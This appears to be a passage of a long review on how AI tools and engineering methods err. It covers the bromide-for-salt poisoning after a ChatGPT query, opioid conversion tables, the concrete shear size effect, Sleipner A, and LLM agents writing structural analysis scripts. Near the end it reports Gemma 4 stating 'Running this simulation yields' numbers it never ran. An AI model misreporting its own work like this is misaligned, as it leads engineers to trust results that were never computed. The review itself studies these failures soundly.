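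The result could well be right, since a tool built for one task often beats a general one. But a company that runs its own test also chooses the questions. If most involve drugs and patients that the tool covers well, the tool will look better than it would in a clinic with more unusual patients. In a stronger test, an independent team would write the questions without knowing what the tool covers, and would report how often the tool declined to answer.

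### Bromide instead of salt

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the best-known case of this kind. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide can replace chloride, and for three months ate sodium bromide instead of table salt, which is sodium chloride.

He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him under a psychiatric order. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the reference range (7.3 mg). He spent three weeks in hospital.

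The doctors who published the case in 2025 didn't have his chat log, so nobody can check how he phrased the question, whether ChatGPT warned him, or whether it had any reason to think he planned to eat the substance. He had also studied nutrition at college and chose to experiment on himself. The case shows that a person can come to serious harm after using a chatbot this way, but we can't tell from it how much the answer was to blame.

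Bromine compounds can replace chlorine compounds in some settings, such as disinfecting hot tubs. The doctors thought the answer he read was probably about a use such as cleaning.

People have deliberately put sodium bromide on food. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, reports that Meredith Clymer, a New York doctor, thought it tasted much like common salt and that epilepsy patients could take it in place of salt on bread, butter or eggs. He prescribed it as a drug, usually at 20 grains three times a day, or about 3.9 g a day. Someone who replaces all their salt with it has no such limit and no doctor watching for side effects.

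Bromide could be harmful as a medicine too. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* reports that doctors once prescribed it for insomnia, anxiety and many other conditions, and that up to 8% of psychiatric patients at the time had raised levels in their blood. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, a 2025 European food safety review, includes more recent cases in which infants taking potassium bromide for seizures had skin eruptions or other ill effects at bromide levels of 890–1,230 mg per litre. An old text that recommends bromide in food may therefore describe a real practice but still be a poor guide to diet.

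The man replaced chloride with bromide, and cutting out the chloride probably made his poisoning worse, because the kidneys remove bromide more slowly when the diet contains little chloride. *Bromide toxicosis (bromism) secondary to a decreased chloride intake after dietary transition* describes a dog with epilepsy that was taking potassium bromide and became unsteady and weak after switching to food with less chloride. Its blood bromide had roughly doubled.

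Bromide can also make a laboratory analyser overstate chloride. Most chemical tests for chloride react even more strongly to bromide, so they can give a chloride reading as high as 170 mmol per litre, when the normal range is 96–106. A man who had avoided chloride for months could therefore appear to have far too much of it. The analyser is accurate for nearly everyone because hardly anyone has much bromide in their blood, and bromide poisoning is now so rare that a doctor may not think of it.

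Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question in October 2026, and none of them repeated the mistake. He thinks the main problem now is what the answers leave out. The result is encouraging, but this was an informal check of one question that had already been in the news, so it doesn't show how chatbots would handle a less famous substitution with the same flaw.

### What a calculator or a lookup can fix

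The NHS system's invented claim that Monomil XL contains an opioid is wrong for every patient, and a product list is enough to disprove it. Statements that are right only in some conditions are harder to catch, because a reviewer can find a source that supports them. A respected table does list 30 mg of morphine beside 20 mg of methadone, and bromide can replace chloride for some purposes. The reviewer also has to check when the statement holds and whether this case meets those conditions. Engineers face a similar difficulty with concrete strength rules that change with the size of the member.

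The usual remedies therefore work for some of these errors and not for others.

| Error | Would a calculator remove it? | Would a reference lookup remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratio for an ordinary opioid pair | Only if it has the right ratio built in | Usually |
| Fixed ratio used for methadone | Only if its ratio changes with the dose | Only if the system also reads the footnote |
| Dangerously high dose of a heart drug | Only if the mistake was in the arithmetic | Probably, if the entry matches the patient and the illness |
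| Research that doesn't fit a miscarriage question | No | No, since OpenEvidence already retrieves its sources |
| Bromide eaten in place of salt | No | Only if the system knows that someone will eat it |

A calculator helps when the method is right but the arithmetic is unreliable. *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?* reports a large improvement over its starting system's 33% accuracy once the system could use validated medical calculators. With methadone, though, a calculator would correctly divide 200 by 1.5 to get 133, but the dose would be dangerous because the method is wrong.

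When a model writes its own calculator, there is a further risk that the program may give a wrong number and no error message. In *Silent numerical failures in large language model–generated pharmacokinetic simulation code*, Omote (2026) tested for such failures in code that language models had written to simulate the anaesthetic propofol in the body. Omote had validation criteria to test the code against, but a doctor with an unusual patient may have nothing comparable.

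Looking up the methadone ratios helps more, but the program still needs instructions that the table doesn't contain. In the MSD bands, 99 mg of morphine converts at 4 to 1 to about 25 mg of methadone, while 100 mg converts at 8 to 1 to 12.5 mg. The extra milligram of morphine halves the methadone dose, although no patient's body changes that abruptly. The lowest band covers doses under 30 mg and the next starts at 31 mg, so a patient on exactly 30 mg fits neither. A pharmacist would use judgment here, but a program may pick a row without flagging the gap.

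References also differ on how much methadone should replace morphine. For 200 mg of morphine a day, Elsevier's table gives 20–40 mg of methadone, which fits the 25 mg from the MSD ratio. But MSD Manuals then cuts the dose to 2.5–6.25 mg, while Elsevier's table includes no further cut of that size. Elsevier does note separately that methadone can relieve pain at 10% of the calculated dose. A system that copied the 20–40 mg from this reputable source but missed that note would give at least three times the MSD starting dose.

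Hospitals don't always agree on a table for converting opioid doses. In *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study in Saudi Arabia, staff described using tables from textbooks, phone apps or memory. One pharmacist had asked three doctors to convert the same opioid patch to oral morphine and got three different answers. Pharmacists there caught conversion errors, but only when they happened to review the order.

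Opioid conversion tables also change. The American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine (AAHPM) has decided to adopt an updated table for its publications. The experts who revised it call for very frequent follow-up during the first week after any switch between opioids, because even a correctly calculated dose can be too high or too low for a particular patient.

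## Predicting the strength of concrete structures beyond the tested range

A methadone conversion ratio that is roughly right at a low dose becomes dangerous at a high one. Similarly, a rule that fits the shallow concrete beams tested in laboratories can greatly overestimate the strength of a beam several metres deep. The main American concrete code contained such a rule for decades. A machine-learning model fitted to the same laboratory tests can make the same error.

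### Why deep beams fail at a lower stress

A load on a beam bends it and produces shear, a tendency for one part of the beam to slide past the next. Too much shear opens a diagonal crack. Designers often add stirrups, steel bars that run up through the beam and hold the two sides of such a crack together. They traditionally leave stirrups out of thick foundation slabs to make construction easier.

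To compare beams of different sizes, engineers divide the shear force at failure by the beam's width and depth, which gives an average stress. Among beams without stirrups that have the same concrete and proportions, deeper beams fail at a lower average stress, which is called the size effect in shear.

Zdeněk Bažant, an engineer at Northwestern University, proposed a formula for it in 1984. Dönmez and Bažant (2018), in *Critique of Critical Shear Crack Theory (CSCT) for fib Model Code Articles*, give it as

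*v* = *v*₀ / √(1 + *d*/*d*₀)

- *v* is the average shear stress at failure.
- *v*₀ is the stress that a very shallow beam of the same kind would reach.
- *d* is the effective depth, measured from the compressed face of the beam to the centre of the main steel bars.
- *d*₀ is the transitional size, which the American code sets at 10 inches (254 mm).

For a beam with an effective depth of 0.3 m, *d*/*d*₀ is 1.18 and the beam fails at 68% of *v*₀. For a 3 m beam, *d*/*d*₀ is 11.8 and the beam fails at 28% of *v*₀. The deep beam therefore fails at 41% of the shallow beam's stress. Although it is ten times as deep, it can resist only about four times as much shear force at the same width.

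The effect is easy to miss in small beams. The formula predicts a drop of only 12% between 100 mm and 200 mm, while the strengths of similar beams in an older American database vary by about 22% (standard deviation divided by mean).

Bažant explains the effect in terms of energy. A crack can grow only if the beam releases enough stored energy to break more concrete. If every dimension in the plane of the beam doubles, breaking the concrete takes about twice as much energy, but the undamaged concrete releases about four times as much at the same stress. The larger beam therefore fails at a lower stress.

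Researchers at the University of Toronto attribute the lower shear strength of deep beams, relative to their size, to crack width. Cracks in a deep beam are farther apart and wider at mid-depth, so their rough faces grip each other less. Dönmez and Bažant object that little force crosses the crack at failure. In their computer simulations, that force was 18% of the shear force in a small beam and 2.9% in a large one.

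This dispute matters most outside the tested range, because two formulas can fit the available tests about equally well and still give different predictions for a much deeper beam. Doubling the depth of a very deep beam lowers the failure stress by 29% in Bažant's formula and by 50% in one simplified crack-width formula. Dönmez and Bažant call the 50% drop thermodynamically impossible.

### A test on a four-metre beam

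*Shear behaviour of thick slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) describes a test of a concrete beam 4 m deep and 25 cm wide, with a span of 19 m. The beam represented a strip cut from a very thick slab. The researchers left stirrups out of one side and pushed down on the beam with a hydraulic jack until that side failed, at 685 kN, roughly the weight of 70 tonnes. They compared this load with the predictions of several design codes.

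| Code | Predicted load | Prediction ÷ test |
|---|---|---|
| American concrete code, 2014 | 2,615 kN | 3.8 |
| Canadian concrete code and American bridge code | 675 kN | 0.99 |
| American concrete code, 2019 | 394 kN | 0.58 |

The 2014 American code did not include the size effect. The 2019 edition does, and its prediction for this beam is very conservative. The factor of 3.8 covers only the load from the jack, but the beam also had to carry its own weight of 48 tonnes. With that weight included, the 2014 code overestimated the total shear force the beam could resist by a factor of about 2.6.

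The team also tested a 300 mm deep beam with the same proportions and concrete from one of the same trucks. It failed at a stress of 1.03 megapascals (MPa), 2.8 times the 0.365 MPa at which the large beam failed. Bažant's formula gives the same ratio for these two depths, but the match is partly luck, since the ratio falls to 2.5 if the stress in each beam is calculated at the failure location given by the Canadian code.

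The two beams belong to a longer series of Toronto tests. Here are the measured strengths of some of the beams without stirrups, divided by the strengths the code predicted. A figure below 1 means the code overestimated the strength.

| Effective depth | Test ÷ 2014 American code | Test ÷ Canadian code |
|---|---|---|
| 110 mm | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 264 mm | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| 450 mm | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| 925 mm | 0.68 | 1.06 |
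| 1,890 mm | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 3,840 mm | 0.38 | 1.01 |

The American rule works well for beams up to about half a metre deep and then gets steadily worse. It dates from 1963, and the beams it was based on had an average effective depth of only 340 mm. Tests at greater depths are still scarce because they are expensive. According to Collins and colleagues, only 10% of shear tests have an effective depth above 610 mm, and only 4% are above 1 m. Builders pour much thicker slabs. The foundation of the Wilshire Grand Center, a 73-storey tower in Los Angeles, is 5.4 m thick, though its designers did take the size effect into account.

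Human experts also had trouble with the four-metre beam. Before the test, the researchers invited academics and practising engineers to predict the result. Half of the 66 entries were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high.

In *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*, Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023) call such contests a lottery because the organisers give entrants the concrete's compressive strength but not its tensile strength or its resistance to cracking. They analysed a similar contest for a 3.56 m beam at Berkeley. Three computer models that all matched the compressive strength predicted failure at 511, 673 and 884 kN, and only the lowest was close to the measured load. The winning entry was off by 2.7%, and Xu and colleagues put the chance of doing that well at about 1%.

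This objection makes the Canadian code's 99% match weaker evidence of accuracy, and the match shouldn't be read as a 1% margin of error. But a variation of about 22% can't plausibly explain why the 2014 American code overestimates strength by a factor of 2.6, and that code's error also grows steadily across the series.

The failure gave little visible warning, because deep beams without stirrups bend very little before they fail in shear.

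### What a model learns from shallow beams

A machine-learning model for shear uses a beam's dimensions, concrete strength and amount of steel to predict the force or stress at which the beam will fail. Developers fit such models to databases of published tests. One of the main databases has 784 tests. If 4% of those beams are deeper than 1 m, the database includes only about 31 beams of that size.

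Researchers have compared many such models with conventional formulas, including David, Olalusi and Awoyera, who studied slender beams without stirrups in *Suitability of Mechanics-Based and Optimized Machine Learning-Based Models*. *Shear strength prediction of RC beams using mechanics-informed machine learning* reports high accuracy for models fitted to 193 beams, all with stirrups. Stirrups largely suppress the size effect, so a model fitted only to beams with stirrups can't learn how much weaker a deep beam without them would be.

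The table compares three simple methods a developer could use to predict the failure stress of the 3,840 mm beam from only the Toronto beams up to 925 mm deep. The actual stress was 0.41 MPa, calculated where the Canadian code expects failure. The methods do not account for small differences in concrete and steel.

| Method | Predicted stress | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that treats the new beam like the deepest one it knows | 0.69 MPa | 1.7 times too high |
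| Straight line through the shallowest and deepest known beams | Below zero | Physically impossible |
| Bažant's formula, matched to the 925 mm beam | 0.37 MPa | 9% too low |

An engineer would reject the negative strength at once. The tree's prediction of 0.69 MPa is more dangerous because it is an ordinary value for a concrete beam.

Whether a model that can't extrapolate errs on the safe side also depends on which output its developer chose. If the same tree predicted force instead of stress, its prediction for the deep beam would be 192 kN, the force that the 925 mm beam resisted. The deep beam actually resisted 393 kN, so the prediction would be safe, at about half the true value.

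### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers usually test a model by setting aside a random share of the data, often 20%, and fitting the model to the rest. With 784 beams, the test set would contain 157, about six of them deeper than 1 m. If the model predicted twice the true strength for those six and were off by 10% on the other 151, its average error would be about 13%, which would still look decent.

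Reporting results for the six deep beams separately would help, but it wouldn't solve the main problem. About 25 other deep beams would be in the training data, so the model could estimate the strength of the six from beams of similar depth. A random split shows how well the model predicts strength within the database's range of depths, but an engineer designing a 5 m slab needs to know how well it does so beyond that range.

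Near-identical beams can inflate the score further. Three of the Toronto beams have almost the same depth, concrete and share of steel, and differ mainly in width. They failed at 0.99, 1.03 and 1.08 MPa. If two of them are in the training data and the third is in the test set, a model can get the third nearly right by repeating the result for either of the other two.

*Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) found that random splits of a solar cell database put near-duplicate recipes in both the training and test sets, so models scored well by recalling them. The researchers then kept all the data from each publication or institution in the same set, and in a separate evaluation tested only on later results. Neural networks and tree-based models could perform similarly on the weaker splits, but the neural networks did significantly better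 on unseen institutions and later discoveries. A random split can therefore also hide which model works better on new data. The ranking may not hold for concrete beams, but shear databases have a similar structure, with many results from a few laboratories.

*Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) uses a stricter test for models that predict the properties of concrete mixtures. The researchers evaluated models on ten random 80/20 splits, but they also trained models on simpler mixtures and tested them on more complex, unseen types. They then moved a few of the unfamiliar mixtures into the training data, to mimic a laboratory that can run only a few new experiments.

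The same study design would suit shear. A developer could fit a model to beams up to 600 mm deep, test it on those above 1 m, and then see how much adding a few deep beams to the training data improves it. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this, so the size of the error in current models is unknown. The nearest result is from the 2023 paper *Embedding Prior Knowledge into Data-Driven Structural Performance Prediction*, in which an ordinary neural network predicted the bending strength of concrete beams accurately within the range of its training data but poorly outside it. Bending should be the easier case, since the major codes give almost identical predictions for it.

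### Building physics into the model

The 2023 study also tried to fix this problem by building existing engineering formulas into the neural network. The combined model did well both inside and outside the training range, and it was much more accurate than the formulas alone.

*A Physics-informed Neural Network Approach for Robust Buckling Load Prediction* (2026) adds physics in other ways to predict how much load from above a thin, cone-shaped shell can carry before it buckles. Small dents can make a real shell buckle far below the theoretical load for a perfect one. The researchers gave the network a strength estimate from mechanics as an input and, during training, penalised any prediction above that theoretical load. The network made fewer large, unsafe overestimates than one without these additions. All the shells were made of Mylar, a plastic film, so the study can't show whether the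 method works for other materials.

A ceiling of this kind rules out some impossible answers, but a prediction below it can still be much too high. For deep beams, the developer would also have to build in a physical rule that failure stress falls with depth, and decide how fast it falls. Bažant and the Toronto researchers disagree about that rate, and few tested beams are deep enough to settle the dispute.

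*Domain-Informed Genetic Superposition Programming* (2025) searches for a formula instead of training a network. Its case study uses 213 beams without stirrups, made of concrete mixed with steel fibres. Separate parts of the formula represent the contributions of the concrete, the fibres and the main reinforcement. An engineer can put a depth of 4 m into each part and see whether the result makes sense, though the formula may still be wrong for deep beams.

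### The loss of Sleipner A

Conventional software can also produce a dangerous error in a concrete structure. Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, was meant to stand on the seabed on a concrete base of 24 hollow cells and four shafts. In August 1991, workers were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for mounting the deck when a wall broke and the base sank. Everyone on board survived. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, puts the economic loss at about $700 million and notes that the impact registered 3.0 on the Richter scale.

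The wall belonged to a tricell, a small triangular space where three of the round cells meet. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reported in October that the platform's owner blamed design errors. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, investigated separately and reached the same main conclusion. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), Norwegian Contractors also commissioned full-scale trials of eight test sections, which confirmed the cause.

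The designers had calculated the forces by finite element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into small connected pieces and calculates how each one deforms. The program approximates the stress within each piece with a simple pattern, which works if the pieces are small enough. Near the end of a tricell wall, the stress changes quickly over a short distance, and the pieces there were too large and too poorly shaped to capture that change. The program still solved its equations, but the shear force it calculated was far too low.

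The calculation underestimated the shear force by 47% according to SINTEF, and by about 45% according to NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation. The true force was therefore 1.8 to 1.9 times the calculated one.

The error then affected the reinforcement. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that, because the analysis had shown so little shear, the wall had no stirrups where it failed. Its T-headed bars, which are steel bars anchored by a plate at the end, were too short. With stirrups higher up the wall, or with these bars about half a metre longer, the tricell could have withstood about 20 m more water.

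*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) describes two simultaneous errors, one in the analysis and one in the reinforcement. They were not fully independent, because the low shear force from the analysis led to the missing stirrups. Anyone checking the reinforcement against that force would have found no reason to add stirrups.

A hand calculation could have exposed the mistake. Water pressing evenly on a symmetrical wall pushes it against its two ends, and each end carries half of the total force. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016) notes that the bending and the force along the wall depend on how flexible the connected parts are, so those need a computer model, but this shear force does not. At a depth of 60 m, for example, seawater presses with about 600 kN on each square metre, so each end of a wall spanning 4 m must carry about 1,200 kN per metre of height. A program that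 reported 640 kN, 47% less, would clearly be wrong.

### More computing or more tests

For both Sleipner A and the deep beam, the method gave a plausible number that erred on the unsafe side, for concrete without stirrups. Past success also gave false reassurance. The 2014 American rule had worked on shallow beams, and Sleipner's base was the twelfth of its type the builder had made.

The remedies are quite different, though. At Sleipner, the missing shear force followed from basic mechanics, which the software already contained. The designers could have divided the wall into smaller pieces and run the analysis again. If the shear force had changed a lot, they would have known that the original pieces were too large. The same check is useful when a language model writes the structural model.

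Training a machine-learning model for longer on the same shallow beams adds no information about deep ones. Several models may agree only because they learned from the same tests. The developer needs tests of deeper beams or a physical law that holds beyond the tested depths.

However, a separate investigation concluded that the size effect had also reduced the shear capacity of the Sleipner wall by about 40%. If so, the designers would have needed both a correct shear force and a strength rule that accounted for the wall's thickness to judge its safety.

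Designers can sometimes avoid extrapolating by changing the structure. After the unreinforced side of the Toronto beam failed, the researchers repaired it and loaded the other side, which had roughly the minimum number of stirrups that the American code requires. That side withstood 2,161 kN, more than three times as much as the first, though its shorter span also helped. The 2014 code's estimate was within 4% of its measured strength, even though the beam was 4 m deep.

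## Language models that analyse beams and frames

Once someone has described an ordinary beam or frame, engineers can calculate the forces in it from mechanics, without a database of past tests. Language models can now write that description from a few sentences or a sketch, and established software then does the calculation. The main danger is that the description is wrong and the software correctly analyses a structure other than the intended one.

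### From a description to a result

A language model first turns the written description into a list of points (nodes) with their coordinates and a list of the beams and columns that join them. It then defines the supports, which limit how certain nodes can move. In a flat frame, a node can move sideways, move up or down, and turn. A fixed support prevents all three movements, a pinned support allows only turning, and a roller allows turning and sliding. The model then gives each beam and column a material and a cross-section, adds the loads, and writes everything as a script for a program such as OpenSees, SAP2000 or ETABS.

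The program's solver uses the script to set up the equations *Ku* = *F*, where *F* lists the loads, *K* describes how stiffly the structure resists each movement, and *u* lists the unknown movements. The solver finds *u* and uses it to calculate the forces and bending moments in every member. The engineer or the language model then reads the output and compares the largest moment with what the member can bear.

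The program usually stops with an error if the script refers to a node that doesn't exist, or if the supports leave the whole frame free to slide. It reports no error if the script uses the wrong type of support, omits a load or gives a column a beam's cross-section, because the equations still have a solution. As with Sleipner A, a completed calculation is no evidence that the model of the structure was right.

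*VFEAgent* (2026), a paper on automating this kind of analysis, reports both obvious mistakes and ones that are easy to miss. It attributes 45% of the failures it studied to models treating the script as a static description, often by leaving out the command that starts the solver. This mistake is easy to notice because the analysis produces no results. Two of the models, Qwen-3-Max and Grok-4, also scored only 0.69 out of 1 for supports and 0.37 for loads, where mistakes can easily go unnoticed.

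### A 6 m beam with the wrong supports

Suppose a 6 m beam carries 20 kN per metre and rests on supports that let its ends turn. The largest bending moment is *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* the span, which gives 20 × 6² / 8 = 90 kNm. If the script fixes the ends instead, the largest moment is *wL*²/12, or 60 kNm. The table compares the two results for a steel beam with a bending stiffness of 16,000 kN·m².

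| | Ends free to turn | Ends fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest moment | 90 kNm, at mid-span | 60 kNm, at the ends |
| Moment at mid-span | 90 kNm | 30 kNm |
| Upward force at each support | 60 kN | 60 kN |
| Deflection at mid-span | 21 mm | 4 mm |

Both results include a smooth moment diagram and a plausible deflected shape. In both, the support forces add up to the full load of 120 kN, so both pass a common check on the output. A code-compliance check that starts from 60 kNm won't reveal the mistake either.

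An engineer who relied on the fixed-end result might choose a beam that can resist 65 kNm when it would have to resist 90 kNm. The error could be worse with a concrete beam, because the designer would put most of the steel in the top of the beam near its ends and provide for only 30 kNm at mid-span, a third of the real moment there.

It isn't safe to always assume that a beam's ends can turn freely. If the beam is rigidly joined to columns, that assumption leaves out the moments that the beam passes into them. Many real connections are only partly rigid, so the right assumption depends on details that a short request may not include.

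### Moving a load along a beam

Researchers at the University of Miami measured how much such details matter in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*. They wrote eight problems about a 10 m beam. In four, the beam had a support at each end, and in the rest it had a pin at the left end and a roller in the middle, leaving the right half unsupported. They moved the load along the beam in 1 m steps and asked LLaMA-3.3 for the support forces 500 times at each position.

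For beams supported at both ends, the model was right 87.1% of the time with a single point load and 93.6% with a load spread over one metre. Accuracy dropped to about 75% when a point load was combined with a spread load. It fell much further when the load was on the overhanging half of a beam, to below 10% in one of the combined-load cases.

The model also did worse when the load was directly above a support, although this case should be easy because that support carries the whole load. In one wrong answer, it split the load equally between the two supports. An equal split is correct for a load in the middle of a beam supported at both ends, a very common textbook problem.

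The researchers summarised the effect of moving the load with a robustness score,

robustness = 1 / (1 + *σ*/*R*)

where *R* is the average share of correct answers across load positions and *σ* is its standard deviation. If *R* is 90% and *σ* is 18 percentage points, the score is 0.83. But a model that was right only 10% of the time at every position would score a perfect 1, because its accuracy never changes. The score is therefore useful only alongside the average accuracy.

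The researchers then had the same model write a script for OpenSees instead of calculating the forces itself. They gave it instructions, a complete worked example and several shorter ones. Accuracy rose above 99% on all eight problems.

Much of this gain came from the examples. On three further problems, the system was right at least 99.6% of the time with the full prompt. It was never right without the complete example, and without the shorter examples it was right 2.6%, 29.6% and 62.3% of the time. An engineer who gives the same model only a description of the problem shouldn't expect similar accuracy.

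Even with the full prompt, the system sometimes added a roller under the free end of the overhanging beam. The researchers think it was reverting to a more common arrangement. Without the roller, a 10 kN load at the free end makes the middle support push up with 20 kN and the left support hold the beam down with 10 kN, and the largest moment is 50 kNm. With it, the roller carries the whole load and the output shows no bending.

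### Scripts that run and scripts that are right

To analyse a frame, a language model must also connect many members correctly. In *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 20 flat frames whose height varied from bay to bay. One, based on Notre-Dame in Paris, went from three storeys to two and back to three. The researchers gave each language model a full written description and ran each problem ten times.

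In April 2026, the same team tested newer models on these frames by asking them for OpenSees, SAP2000 and ETABS scripts (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*). The table combines the OpenSees results from both papers. Its last column is derived from the other two columns.

| Model | Scripts that ran | Scripts that were right | Wrong among those that ran |
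|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 18% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 79% | 0% |

The last column matters most for safety. About two-thirds of the GPT-5.2 scripts that ran without error were still wrong. One placed a beam across the whole frame at a level that the middle bay didn't reach, and another connected the supports to each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out nodes, connected bays that weren't next to each other and added a storey. Gemini 3 Pro's failures were much safer because all of its wrong scripts failed to run.

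Neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 3 Pro produced a correct result in SAP2000 or ETABS, usually because they got the file format wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote "LOAD PATTERNS" as a table heading where SAP2000 accepts only "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS". This makes the models useless for automation in these programs, but the errors can't mislead an engineer when the file won't open.

The Miami team's own system scored 98% in OpenSees, 100% in SAP2000 and 99% in ETABS. It divides the work among several language-model agents. Some work out the nodes, members, supports and loads and write them to a shared file, which others translate into a script for each program. The team used two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and LLaMA-3.3.

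Dividing the work seems to help. When Geng and colleagues had one agent handle both the geometry and the code for three frames in the 2025 study, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, even though the code still ran and the agent had the same rules and template. A typical script left out a corner node where one bay rose above its neighbour.

However, the comparison with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro was uneven. The Miami system had the format rules for each program in its prompts, while the other models got only the description and the required file type. The 0% scores therefore mostly measure whether a model remembers a commercial program's file format. A fairer test would give every model the same format guide and let it correct files that the program rejects.

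### From flat frames to whole buildings

In June 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, by Geng, Franklin and colleagues, extended the approach to ten three-dimensional frames, some with setbacks, open atriums or L-shaped plans. They described each building as a grid, with a number of storeys for each cell. They counted a run as correct only if every structural response they compared was within 1% of the value from a model they had built by hand.

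GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0% in SAP2000. SAP2000 could import only 4% of GPT-5.4's scripts and 47% of Gemini's, and many of the imported scripts contained further errors. For one building, GPT-5.4 extended the atrium across the full width of the floor in one run and put floor slabs in the wrong places in another run.

The multi-agent system averaged 90%. Most of its remaining errors were wrong cross-sections and omitted or invented loads. In this test, columns were more than twice as stiff as beams in bending about their stronger axis and 15 times as stiff about the weaker one. A column with a beam's cross-section would therefore bend far too easily in the analysis but look normal in a drawing of the frame's layout.

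The system has automatic checks for duplicate nodes, members with missing ends and columns that aren't vertical. The paper describes no similar check on whether each member has the right section or each load is in the right place. Geng and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the length of the text the agents have to process. The lack of checks probably contributes too, because the system tries again after an error in the geometry but not after one in the loads.

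### What the 98–100% covers

The high scores on the 20 flat frames come from 200 runs in each program. These runs tested many shapes but only one set of conditions. Every frame had fixed bases, linear elastic members, and the same pattern of loads, with a sideways push on the left at each floor and an even load on every beam.

All 20 frames had fixed bases, so the tests can't show whether the Miami system would model pinned bases when the description specifies them. Treating them as fixed would matter because, in a one-storey frame with a very stiff beam, pinned bases allow four times as much sideways movement as fixed ones and double the largest moment in the columns.

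Linear elastic analysis also leaves out buckling. A 5 m column with a bending stiffness of 3,200 kN·m², as in one example from the 2025 study, buckles at about 1,260 kN if its ends can turn but not move sideways. This load is *π*²*EI*/*L*², where *EI* is the bending stiffness and *L* the height. A linear analysis will report a force of 2,000 kN in that column without any warning. An engineer would normally check buckling separately, but these tests didn't cover that step.

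All ten buildings also had the same simple load pattern. Real designs may have to account for a heavy machine in one bay, wind from either side, or a load on some floors but not others. The June results give some reason for concern about these cases, because the system left out or added loads even with the simple pattern.

Every description also followed a complete template, so no run tested what happens when a user forgets to specify the supports. A system should then ask for them rather than assume a likely type and continue the analysis.

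Geng and colleagues suggest comparing results across the three programs, as engineers often do. This could catch a translation error in one of the scripts, but not a wrong support in the shared file, because all three programs would then analyse the same wrong frame and give matching results.

The system may also work on other structures, as the beam version handled some new support positions and upward loads well. But nobody has published the equivalent test for frames, so the 98–100% accuracy has been shown only for rectangular frames with fixed bases.

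### When the language model does the calculation

In the Miami systems, an established solver does the arithmetic. In a test published in Structure magazine, GPT-5 had to do the whole analysis itself. Two engineers at San Diego State University gave it drawings of five structures, with three independent attempts at each, and compared its answers with hand calculations. All five structures were statically indeterminate, meaning that analysing them requires the stiffness of the members as well as the balance of forces.

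GPT-5 read the drawings correctly, including the lengths, loads and supports. It then chose a textbook method and wrote and ran its own program. The answers were often wrong, sometimes by a lot, and it could get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The frame tests had nearly the opposite problem, since the solver was reliable but the description was wrong. The engineers suggest having the AI prepare input for established software, so that a person can check the input before running the analysis.

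An older test shows that direct calculation can be misleading. In *Evaluation of Current Generative AI Chatbots for Their Use in Structural Engineering*, Campbell, Phillips and Kirkpatrick (2025) asked five chatbots, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 60 questions. Reviewers rated 43–68% of each chatbot's answers as fully accurate and 17–22% as plainly inaccurate. The first range slightly understates the chatbots' accuracy, because the reviewers also marked answers down for unreadable equations.

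All five failed a question about the strength of a 20-foot steel column with pinned ends. The correct answer was 399 kips (thousands of pounds of force). SE GPT, a chatbot from an American structural engineering association, answered 7,156. Among other mistakes, ChatGPT used the stress at which steel yields instead of the lower stress that allows for buckling. With the column's correct area, this mistake alone would give about 806 kips.

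The smaller error is probably more dangerous because it is harder to notice. An experienced engineer should immediately reject a capacity of 7,156 kips, which is about eight times the force that would make a short piece of the same column yield. A capacity of 806 kips is wrong by a factor of two for this column but would be reasonable for a short column of that size.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, compared the two approaches directly, using 20 problems that involved calculating the probability that part of a structure would fail. In their system, language models set up the problem and write the code, but only a solver may produce the numbers. They also gave the same problems to Gemma 4, the system's main model, and asked it to answer without tools.

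The median error in the failure probability was 3.8% with the solver and 76.6% without it. In one of its direct answers, Gemma 4 introduced its numbers with "Running this simulation yields the following approximate values", although it had no way to run a simulation. A reader would have had no reason to doubt that it had run one.

The solver didn't prevent every serious error. All 20 analyses ran, but for a bridge girder the system reported a failure probability of 0.12%, when the reference value was 2.3%, about 19 times higher. The system had chosen a quick method that treats the boundary between safe and failed states as nearly straight, and for this girder the boundary was strongly curved. Gemma's direct answer was closer. The system offers a refined calculation after the quick one, but the user has to know that it is needed.

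### Results from the newest models

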